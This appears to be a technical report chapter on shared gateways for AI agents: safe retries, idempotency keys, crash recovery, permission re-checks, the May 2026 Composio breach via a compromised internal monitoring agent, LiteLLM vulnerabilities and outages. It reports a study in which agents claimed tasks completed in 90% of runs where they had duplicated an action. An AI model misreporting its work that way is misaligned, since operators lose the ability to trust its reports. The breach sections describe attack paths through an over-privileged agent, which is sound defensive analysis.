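The shared layer is usually the best place to handle retries. Every agent's failures pass through it, so it can distinguish a service that is down from one agent's bad request. It can also store each service's request limits and check its log for actions it has already carried out. It should still return errors to the model when only the model can correct them, such as a badly formatted date.

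### A refund whose reply never arrives

Suppose a support agent issues an $80 refund, which the refund policy allows without approval. The gateway sends the request to the payment service, but no reply arrives. The service may never have received the request, may have received it and failed, or may have paid the $80 and had its reply lost. The gateway can't tell these cases apart because each produces the same timeout. The customer gets $160 if the gateway retries after a successful payment, and nothing if it gives up after a failed one.

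One remedy is to look up the customer's refunds before retrying. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this in a simulation with one model. When faults were frequent, checking first cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. Each setting had only 25 runs. The comparison agent was told to retry without checking, so the benefit over an ordinary agent may be smaller.

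A lookup can also mislead, because the payment service may still be working on the first request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in 25,930 runs on six simulated services. Li told the agents to do everything exactly once, and the frontier models usually checked before retrying. When the service had acted and only the reply was missing, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, the lookup found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, because that fault produces no error and nothing prompts the model to check. Li caused these faults deliberately, so the rates don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use.

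Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose the refund request has either vanished or will go through after a delay. Until it goes through, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases. An agent has to retry in the first case to finish the task, so it will also retry in the second if the delay is long enough. If the agent retries within time *T* of the timeout, and lookups lag by *λ*, any delay longer than *T + λ* produces a duplicate refund.

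Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of Li's runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no lookup (13%) than when they had a reliable one (28%), because without one they usually asked a person.

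Automatic retries can repeat actions even when the model is cautious about retrying. Li added a common type of automatic retry, which resends a request up to three times after a timeout or server error without informing the model. The share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Retrying only after errors that meant the service had rejected the request made almost no difference. A layer can therefore safely retry a request that a service rejected for exceeding its limits, but needs a better way to handle timeouts.

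### One key for each intended action

An action is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. An idempotency key, a unique string that identifies an intended action, can make a refund idempotent. The gateway would proceed like this:

```
key = the saved key for this refund, or a new one if none exists
save the key and the details of the refund in the log
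send the refund request with the key
if no reply arrives:  send the same request with the same key
```

The payment service stores each key along with the result. If it has already paid the refund, it returns the original result without paying again. If it never received the first request, it pays now. If it is still processing the first request, the matching key prevents a second payment. The gateway can therefore retry without checking which case applies.

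When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the original request was still in progress caused a duplicate.

If the model issues the call again with a new key, the payment service treats it as a new refund and the customer gets $160. This happened only twice in that part of Li's study, and both times it caused a duplicate. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that whether a model reuses the correct key can depend on wording. It gave models the correct key for a retry and mentioned a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose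 correctly every time. The second label is misleading, but an agent could encounter similar text in a tool's output.

It is therefore safer for the layer to create the key and replace any new one the model supplies on a retry, as Li recommends. The layer then has to recognise when two calls are for the same intended action. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. Two genuine $80 refunds on one order could share a key, so the customer would not receive the second. A retry just after the window ended would get a new key and might refund the customer twice. A company could avoid both problems by basing the key on something the model doesn't write, such as the return number in a warehouse record.

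Keys also depend on the service accepting them. In Li's default setup, only two of the 11 types of action that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. Services that accept keys may later delete them. Liu and colleagues assume that the service keeps each key for 24 hours, after which reusing it no longer makes a retry safe.

Without a key, the layer can check the service's records and ask a person if the result is still unclear. Designers should be careful about what the model is told to expect from these checks. One of Li's layers had a notice telling the model that it would check before any identical retry, but the check couldn't detect a request still in progress. With that layer, GPT-6 Sol asked a person about delayed requests in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

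### MCP's idempotency hint

An MCP server can mark a tool with "idempotentHint" to indicate that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. The default is false. Closing a support ticket is idempotent, but repeating a call that adds a comment would post the comment twice. Whether a refund is safe to repeat depends on whether it is full or partial. A full refund of a charge can normally happen only once, but an agent could refund $80 of a $400 order several times.

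The hint is a claim by the tool's author, who may be mistaken or dishonest. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) tell clients to trust these annotations only if they trust the server, and to rely on other controls for guarantees. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. A gateway's operator can test important tools and keep a separate list of those that are safe to repeat. Wrongly including a tool on this list is worse than wrongly omitting one, because it can cause a second payment rather than some unnecessary caution.

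A client may repeat a call even when nothing has failed. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server that needs more information returns a request for it, and the client sends the original call again with the answers. A gateway that blocked every call resembling an earlier one would break this exchange.

### Resuming after a crash

If the agent's program or the gateway crashes during a task, a new process can resume from a durable log, as in Anthropic's agent service. To avoid repeating actions, the layer has to record the refund and its key before sending the request, and record the result afterwards. If the new process finds a refund with no recorded result, it can send the request again with the same key.

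If the log contains only completed steps, the new process has no record of a refund that was in progress. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes this problem in a payment agent built with the agent framework LangGraph. The agent made a payment and checked the receipt in one step, and LangGraph saved its progress only after the whole step finished. When the receipt check failed, the agent resumed from before the payment and paid again.

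Language models make recovery harder, because a restarted agent may write a slightly different request with a new reference number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point saved just before an irreversible action. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the restore. They tested only one model, but they also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured each tool call took effect exactly once.

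In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a layer that keeps a durable record of each approved action and its key. They interrupted and restarted the layer in 12,000 tests and found no duplicates when the receiving service respected the keys, but duplicates occurred despite the record when the service ignored them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A task can fail permanently after some of its steps have succeeded. For example, an agent handling a return might create a shipping label before the payment service rejects the refund. The layer can then take a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one, by cancelling the label. If several steps succeeded, the layer can use the log to find them and compensate for them in reverse order. The agent should email the customer last, because a sent email can't be undone, only followed by a correction.

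Compensation may not remove all the harm. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, and the customer may have been short of money in the meantime. A compensating action is also a tool call that can fail or run twice, so it needs its own key.

A company also has to detect any duplicated actions that do occur. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. The company therefore needs to compare the layer's log with the payment service's records instead of relying on the agent's report.

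### How retries multiply

Even retries that are safe to repeat can overload a service. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt fails and *n* the maximum number of attempts. If failures are independent, the second attempt happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p²*, and so on. The expected number of attempts is

1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1) = (1 − p^n)/(1 − p).

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 3, the expected number of attempts per call is 1.75, and the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. In a complete outage, *p* is 1, so every call leads to three attempts.

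Now suppose the model, the gateway and the web library each make up to three attempts. The library makes three for each attempt by the gateway, which makes three for each attempt by the model, so one intended call can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The average depends on how often attempts fail:

| Attempts that fail | Average requests with one retrying layer | Average requests with three retrying layers |
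|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 9.42 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

Retries at extra layers add almost no load while a service is healthy, so a company may not discover them until an outage. It can avoid most of the added load by letting only one layer retry.

Retries prolonged an outage at OpenAI on 3 February 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration change caused errors from 12:12 p.m. Pacific time, and many users couldn't log in. Their software kept retrying the login, which overloaded other systems and made configuration changes slower to distribute. OpenAI fixed the problem by disabling the faulty setting, and most regions recovered by 1:03 p.m. One region took until 3:05 p.m. because the corrected configuration was slow to reach it. The retries were login attempts, not agents' tool calls, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the two-hour difference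 they caused.

There are three common ways to limit retry traffic. The first is to wait a random time before each retry and raise the maximum wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, then four. Without the randomness, a thousand agents that lost their connections at the same moment would all retry at the same moment. If the service specifies how long to wait, the gateway should wait at least that long.

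A retry budget caps the gateway's total retries. If retries are limited to 10% of original calls, an outage can raise the gateway's traffic by at most 10%, instead of tripling it.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service. For example, once half of the last 100 calls have failed, the gateway might reject new calls immediately for 30 seconds, then let one through as a test. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. OpenAI promised after its outage to add circuit breakers. Microsoft warns that an agent's aggressive retries can take down other services and that MCP has no built-in circuit breaker, so the gateway's operator has to add one. The breaker should ignore errors specific to one customer, such as an expired token, because they could otherwise block calls for everyone else.

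### Permission has to be checked again

Complete mediation covers retries too, so the gateway has to evaluate the policy again before each one. For example, an employee may have left the company while a call was waiting. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a gateway that checks before execution whether a permission has expired or been revoked and how many calls it still allows. A call and its retry with the same key should count only once towards a refund limit, because together they can produce only one refund.

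Blocking the retry doesn't reveal whether the first attempt succeeded, so the layer still has to look up the result or ask a person to do so. In Xu and colleagues' design, withdrawing permission instead stops only actions that haven't started, and the layer finishes any that have, using their original keys. This avoids leaving work half done. However, if the payment service never received the first request, the retry makes the payment for the first time after somebody has withdrawn permission. That may be acceptable for an $80 refund, but not for a call that gives someone access to a database.

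An agent may also use one approval twice. Suppose a manager approves a $350 refund and the reply goes missing. The agent asks again, and the layer issues a new single-use token based on the same approval. Xu and colleagues found that agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of 10,152 simulated runs with uncertain results, and in 58% of the runs where the confirmation had gone missing. Some of these repeats would have been harmless, because the first attempt had failed. In a separate test, several systems that check whether an action is permitted, including *Progent*, stopped no repeats because they kept no lasting record of which approvals agents had used.

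Such a record has to survive when someone restores an agent to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that recovery can bring back a revoked permission. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem with used approvals. A service that checked only an approval's signature accepted it again in both of their trials, while one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every repeat.

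## What happens when the shared layer is broken into?

An attacker who takes over a component can read and do whatever that component can. The extent of this access is often called the blast radius. If an agent holds only its own Slack token, the blast radius is one Slack account. An attacker who takes over a hosted platform may gain access to the mailboxes and code repositories of people who have never heard of it.

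In May 2026, an intruder broke into Composio, the hosted integration service. Most of what outsiders know about the breach comes from a bulletin that Composio (2026) updated between 21 and 27 May, while it was still investigating.

### How the intruder moved through Composio

Composio used an internal agent to monitor its infrastructure and report failing connectors, the code that links the platform to outside services. The intruder tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated, until one gave access to this agent.

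From there, the intruder gained higher-level access to the automated systems that repair connectors, which presumably need permission to change how tools work. The intruder then registered malicious tool definitions in the environment where Composio runs tools, gained further privileges step by step, and could eventually run any code in the tool-execution sandbox.

Composio doesn't report that code escaped from the sandbox, or explain how the intruder went from running code there to reaching customers' tokens. Anthropic's proxy keeps tokens out of the sandbox, but Composio doesn't describe how its own system handles them.

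A policy on tool calls offers little protection against this type of attack. A rule that lets an agent use a tool to read GitHub issues can't help if an intruder has replaced the code that runs under the tool's name. Stored fingerprints of tool descriptions, as in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, might have flagged a change, unless the repair systems also had permission to approve it.

Composio considers the intruder highly skilled and "likely augmented by advanced AI systems", because the attack was fast and the intruder knew Composio's internal architecture. That knowledge could also have come from Composio's production code, since one of the leaked GitHub tokens was the company's own and gave access to it. Composio doesn't say when the intruder obtained that token.

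### What leaked and what may have leaked

A connection is one user's authorised link to one service, such as Priya's Gmail account. Composio listed the connections it had confirmed as leaked and said they made up about 0.3% of its active connections.

| What the intruder reached or may have reached | Number | What Composio established |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub connections | 5,001 | Leaked |
| Connections to other services | 41, including 19 internal test accounts | Leaked |
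| Composio API keys in a cache | 5,241 | The intruder probably had access |
| All active connections | Roughly 1.7 million, calculated from the 0.3% | No evidence of a leak for the other 99.7% |

Because Composio rounded the percentage, the true total could be from 1.4 to 2 million. The 41 other connections included 12 to Gmail and one or two each to services such as Slack, Notion and Jira. Composio doesn't explain why GitHub accounts for over 99% of the list.

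The 5,241 API keys were in an auxiliary cache, a separate service that keeps copies of data for quick access. A customer's application uses its Composio key to call the platform and, depending on the key's permissions, can use every connection the customer's own users have made. One stolen key could therefore matter more than one stolen GitHub token, or not at all if the customer had only been testing the product.

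Composio declined to say what data the intruder had read in the connected accounts. The harm could be considerable, since a GitHub token can let its holder read and change private code and alter the automated jobs that release it.

### Deleting keys and revoking tokens

Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. It published its first notice quickly, by 11:45 that morning, but its advice kept changing over the following days as the investigators found more.

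Composio revoked every user's GitHub token, including those with no sign of a leak. Early on 23 May, it warned that API keys might have leaked too. It revoked the 5,241 cached keys and told all its customers to create new keys by 11 p.m. that day. At the deadline it began deleting every key created before 11 p.m. on 22 May, so customers who hadn't switched lost service until they did. It also limited the remaining keys to network addresses each customer had recently used, and replaced credentials of its own, including encryption keys.

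Composio could easily delete its own API keys because it decides whether to accept them. But a token for Gmail or Slack keeps working until Google or Slack cancels it, so Composio had to send revocation requests to each service. By 24 May it had revoked what it could across about 100 services. It also asked more than 50 providers, including OpenAI, Shopify and Datadog, to flag and cancel credentials that might have leaked. In many of these cases, Composio had no direct way to reach the credentials' owners.

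Some credentials stayed valid. If an administrator had approved an app for a whole organisation, for example, Google could refuse to revoke the token even though it still worked. Most services offer no way for a platform to cancel an API key a user has typed in. Composio puts the share of connections it couldn't revoke at under 5%. If that is a share of all active connections, as many as 84,000 could be affected, far more than the 5,042 confirmed leaks.

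Users could also easily believe they had cut off access when they hadn't. Deleting a connection in Composio removes the platform's copy of the token but doesn't necessarily cancel the token at the outside service, so anyone who had already copied it could keep using it.

### What dependent companies had to do

Hyperagent, an agent service, used Composio to reach its customers' accounts at other companies. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of the response. Late on 21 May, Composio told Hyperagent that the breach had affected GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent's customers. Hyperagent informed those customers the next day.

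On 23 May, Hyperagent found further unusual activity connected with its Composio account. Composio had no confirmation that the intruder had taken other tokens, but couldn't rule it out. Hyperagent then turned off every integration that ran through Composio. It said the exposure may have started at 06:00 UTC on 21 May, about two hours before the start of the period Composio had told customers to check on GitHub.

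After the breach at Composio, Hyperagent checked for itself that the tokens Composio reported as revoked no longer worked. It couldn't do the remaining checks for its users, so it asked them to sign in to each connected service, confirm that Composio no longer had access, and review the account's recent activity. Anyone who had entered an API key also had to cancel it at that service and create a new one.

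Information also moved slowly along this chain. Composio had revoked its Vercel keys by 9:30 a.m. on 24 May, but it didn't add this to its bulletin until 12:53 p.m. At noon, Hyperagent's page still gave Vercel, a web-hosting company, as an example of a service whose keys only the user could cancel.

Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, was less affected. It used Composio for some connections in its Slack agent and workflow products, but its GitHub and GitLab connections had never gone through the platform. Mintlify replaced the affected credentials, notified the customers involved and found no sign that anyone had broken into its own systems. It ended its existing Composio integrations but was still discussing with Composio how to restore the features securely.

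### Where did the break-in start?

Commentators describe the entry point differently from Composio. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) writes that the intruder used an employee's stolen Gmail token to read the employee's mail, intercepted a "magic link" (an emailed link that signs a person in without a password), and used it to enter the monitoring agent.

Composio reports that the intruder used certain employees' Gmail tokens to sign in to auxiliary systems by magic link. But it lists this separately from its main account, which begins with the exploits against the monitoring agent. It also says the intruder abused this route from Composio's staging system, the copy of the product that developers use for testing. The intruder may therefore have already been inside before using the Gmail tokens, but the bulletin isn't clear enough to establish the order of events.

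The order of events affects what to fix first. If Kapoor is right, the initial weakness was a login method that let in anyone who could read an employee's mail. If the attack began with the monitoring agent, it was in software that Composio had exposed to attack. In either case, the agent's access to the repair systems let the intruder continue.

Kapoor also treats the 5,241 API keys as stolen, whereas Composio says the intruder likely had access to them. The "10,242 doors" in Kapoor's subtitle are these keys plus the 5,001 GitHub tokens. That total combines possible thefts with confirmed ones, and it counts a key that may give access to many accounts the same as a token that gives access to one. Kapoor's employer, Material Security, sells software that detects misused OAuth tokens, so it benefits from a version of events that starts with a misused token.

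### One customer key in Cyera's laboratory

In Morag's test at Cyera, one request with a full-access Composio key returned the stored credentials for Gmail, GitHub and CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. New Composio keys have no access by default. The Gmail credentials included an access token and a refresh token. The researchers could also have Composio fetch the account's last ten emails without handling the Gmail token themselves.

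If the customer deletes the key, Composio refuses further requests that use it. But Morag points out that the stolen tokens work without Composio, and remain valid at Google, GitHub and CircleCI until somebody cancels each one. A company that finds its key on a public website and immediately replaces it may therefore think the incident is over while the attacker still has access.

This is clearest for the GitHub token and the CircleCI key. Using a Gmail refresh token normally also requires the OAuth client's secret, which Morag doesn't report obtaining. Without that secret, the attacker would lose access to the mailbox when the current access token expired.

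Someone with such a key can immediately do anything that any of the revealed credentials permits. Xu combined sets of permissions in the same way. In the test, this included reading and deleting all the mail in the account, sending mail from it, changing private code, and reading the settings of CircleCI's automated jobs.

The union is only the minimum an intruder can reach, because some operations reveal new credentials. A mailbox receives password resets and sign-in links, and the settings of automated jobs often contain keys to a company's cloud account. Each new credential adds its own operations, so the intruder's reach keeps growing until no operation reveals another credential. At Composio, the intruder used employees' Gmail tokens to sign in to other systems.

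Morag gave the test key the widest permissions available, so the test shows the worst case rather than a typical leak. But keys do leak. Cyera found dozens of keys for Composio and similar platforms in public files, and in one case a vice-president of engineering had put a Composio key in a public code repository. Morag published the test in August 2026 without saying when it took place. Composio had announced in May that one of its APIs would hide access tokens for every account, even if the customer had turned masking off, so the researchers may have run the test before that change or used a different route.

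### How reassuring is the 0.3%?

Composio found no evidence of a leak for about 99.7% of its connections. Its investigators named each affected service, and nearly all the confirmed leaks involved GitHub. Hyperagent had no confirmation that anyone had misused its customers' tokens, and Mintlify found no intrusion. The breach therefore doesn't support the claim that an attacker who gets into a platform automatically obtains everything in its vault.

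The figure may be too low, because Composio counted only connections whose tokens it knew had leaked. An intruder who copied a customer's cached API key could have used it to request more tokens, as Cyera did in its laboratory, at least where the customer had turned masking off. These requests would have looked much like the customer's own, except for their network address. Composio published the intruder's addresses so that customers could search their logs, but an outside service may keep only short or incomplete records.

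After listing the confirmed leaks, Composio wrote, "Beyond this, the impact is not known." The 0.3% is therefore best read as a lower limit on the share that leaked, and nothing published by 27 May gives an upper limit.

Composio deleted keys for all its customers and revoked tokens for people whose connections had probably never been touched, because nobody could tell quickly enough which ones were safe. The work a breach causes depends on what the intruder might have reached, which on a shared platform can be hundreds of times more than investigators can confirm.

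### Three failed checks in LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, is different because each organisation runs its own copy. It mainly sends requests to many companies' language models through one interface, but it can also connect agents to MCP tools. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, one LiteLLM gateway can hold a key for every model provider it uses. It may also have permissions in the organisation's cloud account and connections to internal services. A security specialist quoted in SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* adds that the gateway also holds prompts and responses, which can themselves be confidential.

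In 2026, CISA added three LiteLLM flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

| Flaw | Check that failed | Who could use it | What it exposed | Fixed in version | Added to CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | The key check treated the caller's text as part of a database query | Anyone who could reach the gateway | The gateway's database and the credentials it manages | 1.83.7 | 8 May |
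| CVE-2026-42271 | The gateway checked for a valid key but not for an administrator's role | Anyone with a valid key | The machine that runs the gateway | 1.83.7 | 8 June |
| CVE-2026-59822 | A failed key check produced an empty authorisation instead of a refusal | Anyone who could reach the gateway | The MCP tools behind it | 1.84.0 | 2 September |

NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw in LiteLLM's key check. The gateway checks whether a key is valid by looking it up in its database. Safe code sends the key separately from the query, so the database treats it only as a value to search for. LiteLLM put the key into the text of the query, so a caller could send a "key" that changed what the query did. Someone without a valid key could use the key check to read the database, and possibly change it.

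SC Media reports that attackers were using this flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. CISA listed it the same day the government's database published its entry, and set a deadline three days later. Operators who waited for the database entry before updating did so after attacks had begun.

CVE-2026-42271 made the gateway a confused deputy. The flaw was in a feature for testing an MCP server before saving its settings. If the server runs on the gateway's own machine, those settings include the command that starts it, and the gateway ran whatever command it received. Only an administrator should choose that command, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, the gateway accepted test requests from any user with a valid key, including those with few privileges.

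Wiz reports that attackers could exploit this flaw without a valid key by combining it with another in Starlette, a web software library. Other researchers have linked the combination to the Qilin ransomware group. Wiz also warns that any product that tests an MCP server by running its start command can have the same weakness.

CVE-2026-59822 is the flaw in LiteLLM's fallback login. According to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the fallback replaced the failed key check with an empty authorisation record. A record with no permissions should stop the caller from doing anything, but LiteLLM let the request through because the record also contained no restrictions.

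Wiz discovered this flaw and later saw attackers try it on its honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to observe attacks. On 9 July, CISA still listed the flaw's exploitation status as "none" in the public record. By 2 September, CISA had added it to its list of exploited flaws, along with six others, including one in Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*. Organisations that had updated to version 1.83.7 after the first two warnings remained vulnerable to this flaw until they installed 1.84.0.

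Some gateways were open to attackers even without a software flaw. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key, which gives control of the whole gateway and appears throughout LiteLLM's quick-start guides. Of those 294, 191 didn't require any key. The scan didn't cover gateways inside company networks, so the share among all installations may be quite different.

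These sources show that attackers exploited the flaws and what the flaws allowed, but not how many organisations lost credentials. Wiz's honeypots attract attackers but hold no real customer data, and a CISA listing doesn't include a victim count. In the attacks Wiz recorded, some intruders only wanted the machine's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Others looked for the master key and checked which models the gateway could reach, perhaps to run their own requests at the owner's expense.

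Composio and LiteLLM also differ in how the damage spreads. One break-in at Composio put thousands of customers at risk. A break-in at one company's LiteLLM gateway normally exposes only that company and whatever it has connected, but attackers can use the same flaw against every gateway that hasn't been updated. Composio could delete everyone's keys in one night, whereas each LiteLLM operator has to notice the warning, install the new version and replace any credentials that may have leaked before the update.

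### The Context AI and Vercel case

A month before the Composio breach, attackers used a smaller company's AI tool to get into Vercel. Kapoor describes how they obtained a Google Workspace token from the tool, used it to enter a Vercel employee's account, and moved on towards customer data. The tool came from Context AI, which had released a consumer product in June 2025 for making documents and presentations with agents.

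Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) describes an incident that affected some of its consumer users but not its business customers, whose installations run in their own environments. A business can still be exposed if somebody connects a work account to the consumer product. A token held by Context AI could give access to a Vercel account even if Vercel wasn't a business customer.

### Standing authority, extra copies and slow revocation

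Standing authority is permission that a program holds all the time, whether or not its current task needs it. In *The Composio breach*, Brazill blames the standing authority of Composio's internal automation and thinks the debate about misled agents focuses on the wrong problem. Composio's account largely supports this view. An agent that only reported failures would have given the intruder information about the platform, but Composio's agent also gave the intruder a route to systems that could change it.

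Operators of a shared layer often have a good reason to give their own automation such authority, even though they would give a customer's agent less freedom. If a connector breaks at 3 a.m. and the repair system has to wait for a person's approval, customers' agents may fail until morning. LiteLLM gateways that run with broad cloud permissions carry a similar risk, because an attacker who can run commands on the machine may get those permissions too.

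Credentials also tend to exist outside the vault. The 5,241 keys at Composio were in a cache, so asking how the company encrypted its vault would not have covered them. In Wiz's honeypots, attackers took LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because no file on disk contained it. A vault can't prevent that kind of theft, because a gateway has to hold a secret in readable form while using it.

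A platform only needs to recognise its own API keys, so it can store each one as a hash, a scrambled value that lets it check a key but not recover it. Stolen hashes would be of little use to an attacker as long as the keys were long and random. Composio announced after the breach that it would show keys only when a customer creates them. It can't store a Gmail token only as a hash, because it must be able to send the original token to Google.

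Attackers have kept looking for these copies. In November 2026, three more companies that provide services to developers disclosed break-ins. In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) links the wave of attacks to the theft of tokens for AI services and to AI tools that speed up the attacks.

Revocation is slow partly because the people who discover a leak often can't cancel the credentials involved. Composio needed the outside services to cancel OAuth tokens and individual users to cancel most API keys. An organisation that does control a credential can still fail to revoke it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that nobody had revoked a gateway's leaked master key, which attackers used to steal GitHub tokens. They then published a malicious release on PyPI, the public registry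 of Python packages. The release stole credentials and installed a backdoor, which put at risk people who had never used the gateway.

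## What happens when the shared layer stops working?

A shared layer can fail without anyone breaking into it. Kumar and colleagues describe their gateway as "the single point" for authentication, guardrails and token caching. If it stops, the company's agents lose all the tools behind it, even if the tools themselves still work.

Loss of service and theft need separate treatment, because a measure against one can make the other worse. A second copy of the vault keeps agents running if the first fails, but it gives an attacker another place to steal from. Replacing every secret after a break-in shuts out the intruder, but it also cuts off any customer or internal service that still uses an old one. Composio had a serious outage three weeks before its breach began on 21 May 2026.

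### The April outage at Composio

Composio's customers can set up triggers, which start an agent when something happens in another service. When someone posts a Slack message, for example, Slack sends Composio a webhook, a web request notifying it of the event. In April 2026, Composio queued these events in a table in its main database, and a background job deleted processed events.

According to Composio's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 May, the clean-up job had been failing since about 6 April. The table had grown so large that the job's queries timed out. The job therefore deleted nothing, and as the table kept growing, each run became less likely to finish. No alert warned the engineers. On the morning of 28 April, the load on the database became high enough to slow everything that used it. Tool calls used the same database, so even customers without triggers had errors and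 timeouts.

The engineers first suspected a new set of Slack triggers, which had increased traffic. They added a cache, switched off the Slack triggers, upgraded the database's storage and turned the older Slack triggers back on, but the load kept climbing. They found the real cause at about 7 a.m. Pacific time on 29 April, nearly 24 hours after the first errors. An hour later they ran a one-off job to clear the table, but it locked data that other queries needed and disrupted the APIs for about 45 minutes. This failed repair caused roughly 85% of the downtime, which totalled about 53 minutes.

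Composio then switched off all webhook triggers and moved them to a separate database, finishing at 12:30 a.m. on 30 April. It says the trigger outage lasted roughly 36 hours and directly affected about 700 customers who used triggers for Slack, Outlook, Notion or HubSpot. According to its timeline, the older Slack triggers were running for about eight of those hours.

These customers had a different problem from those whose tool calls failed. A failed call returns an error, and the layer can often retry it. But Composio did not store events that arrived while triggers were off and could not recover them later. An agent that answers support requests in Slack would not have started when requests arrived, and its owner would have had to search Slack for them. Events are easier to recover with polling triggers, which regularly check a service for new events. When Composio's polling triggers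 failed in January 2026, the company collected the missed events afterwards (Composio, 2026).

With a separate database, a surge of incoming events should no longer slow tool calls. Composio also added alerts to its maintenance jobs, began replacing the table with a purpose-built message queue, and promised independent review of risky one-off repairs. In autumn 2026 webhook processing slowed again, but this time Composio kept the backlog and worked through it. The changes may have helped, though the second problem may also have been milder.

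In April, many customers had to contact Composio to find out what was happening. It has since promised to notify customers within 30 minutes of detecting a major incident and then provide hourly updates, which would help them decide whether to switch to a backup.

### When X suspended the shared credentials

On 9 February 2026, X suspended the app that Composio's customers shared, and everyone who relied on the app's credentials lost access at the same time. An earlier report, also titled *Incident Report* (2026), attributes the disruption to X's new pay-per-use pricing and policy changes, and doesn't mention abuse by any customer.

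Composio's *Notice history* (2026) lists the incident as lasting 173 hours, just over a week, but the shared credentials were not restored. Composio closed the incident after telling customers to register with X and reconnect, so each customer's outage lasted until they had done both. Spare servers would not have helped, because Composio's own systems were working.

Other services have caused similar problems. In September 2025 Google restricted Composio's default credentials for about 21 hours. Composio supplied replacements, but these couldn't delete emails or search Google Drive. Customers with their own registrations were not affected. In June 2026 Linear, a project-tracking service, limited how fast Composio could renew tokens for connections that used Composio's registration, and some tool calls failed for hours.

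### Downtime after the May breach

Composio's response to the breach interrupted its service several times. The dates and durations below come from Composio's *Incident history* (2026) and its security bulletin.

| Change | What stopped working | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing internal secrets | All webhook and trigger deliveries | 5 hours 43 minutes on 22 May |
| Revoking command-line logins | Composio's command-line program | 32 hours from 24 May |
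| Disguising the authentication code | The dashboard | About 15 hours from 24 May |
| Firewall blocking | Many valid tool calls | 8 hours 30 minutes on 26 May |
| Limiting API keys to recently used network addresses | Valid calls from other addresses | Until the customer changed the key's settings or made a new key |

A misconfiguration during the replacement of secrets caused the trigger outage by cutting off communication between the internal service that detected events and the one that delivered them. Composio says the dashboard outage was deliberate, and that it disguised its code because a leaked token had given the intruder access to the code. Composio doesn't explicitly connect the command-line and firewall problems with the breach, but the timing makes a connection likely.

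A company can reduce this type of downtime by practising how to replace secrets before an emergency. It can also let its services accept both the old and new secrets for a few minutes, although an intruder who has the old one can also use it then.

Some customers also disconnected from Composio themselves. Hyperagent turned off all its Composio integrations. Mintlify disabled its affected features, according to a notice reposted by the outage tracker IsDown (2026). Their users lost those features whether or not Composio was running.

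### What the uptime figures measure

Composio's *Notice history* (2026) lists 96.91% uptime in May for one group of components, equivalent to about 23 hours of downtime. The group appears to be "Composio For You", judging by the order of the groups on the status page. An incident notice from July suggests that this group includes the command-line program and Connect MCP, a service through which users start MCP sessions.

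The main platform, which includes tool execution, had 99.79% uptime in May, equivalent to about an hour and a half of downtime. Triggers had 99.15% uptime, equivalent to about 6.3 hours of downtime, and the failed replacement of secrets would account for most of that.

These hours are probably weighted, so they may understate how long users had problems. GitHub describes a common method in which a major outage counts in full, a partial outage counts for 30% of its length, and degraded performance doesn't count. Composio doesn't publish its method, but these weights fit at least one of its figures. A partial outage of 2 hours 37 minutes in July would count as 47 minutes, giving the dashboard's published uptime of 99.89% for the month.

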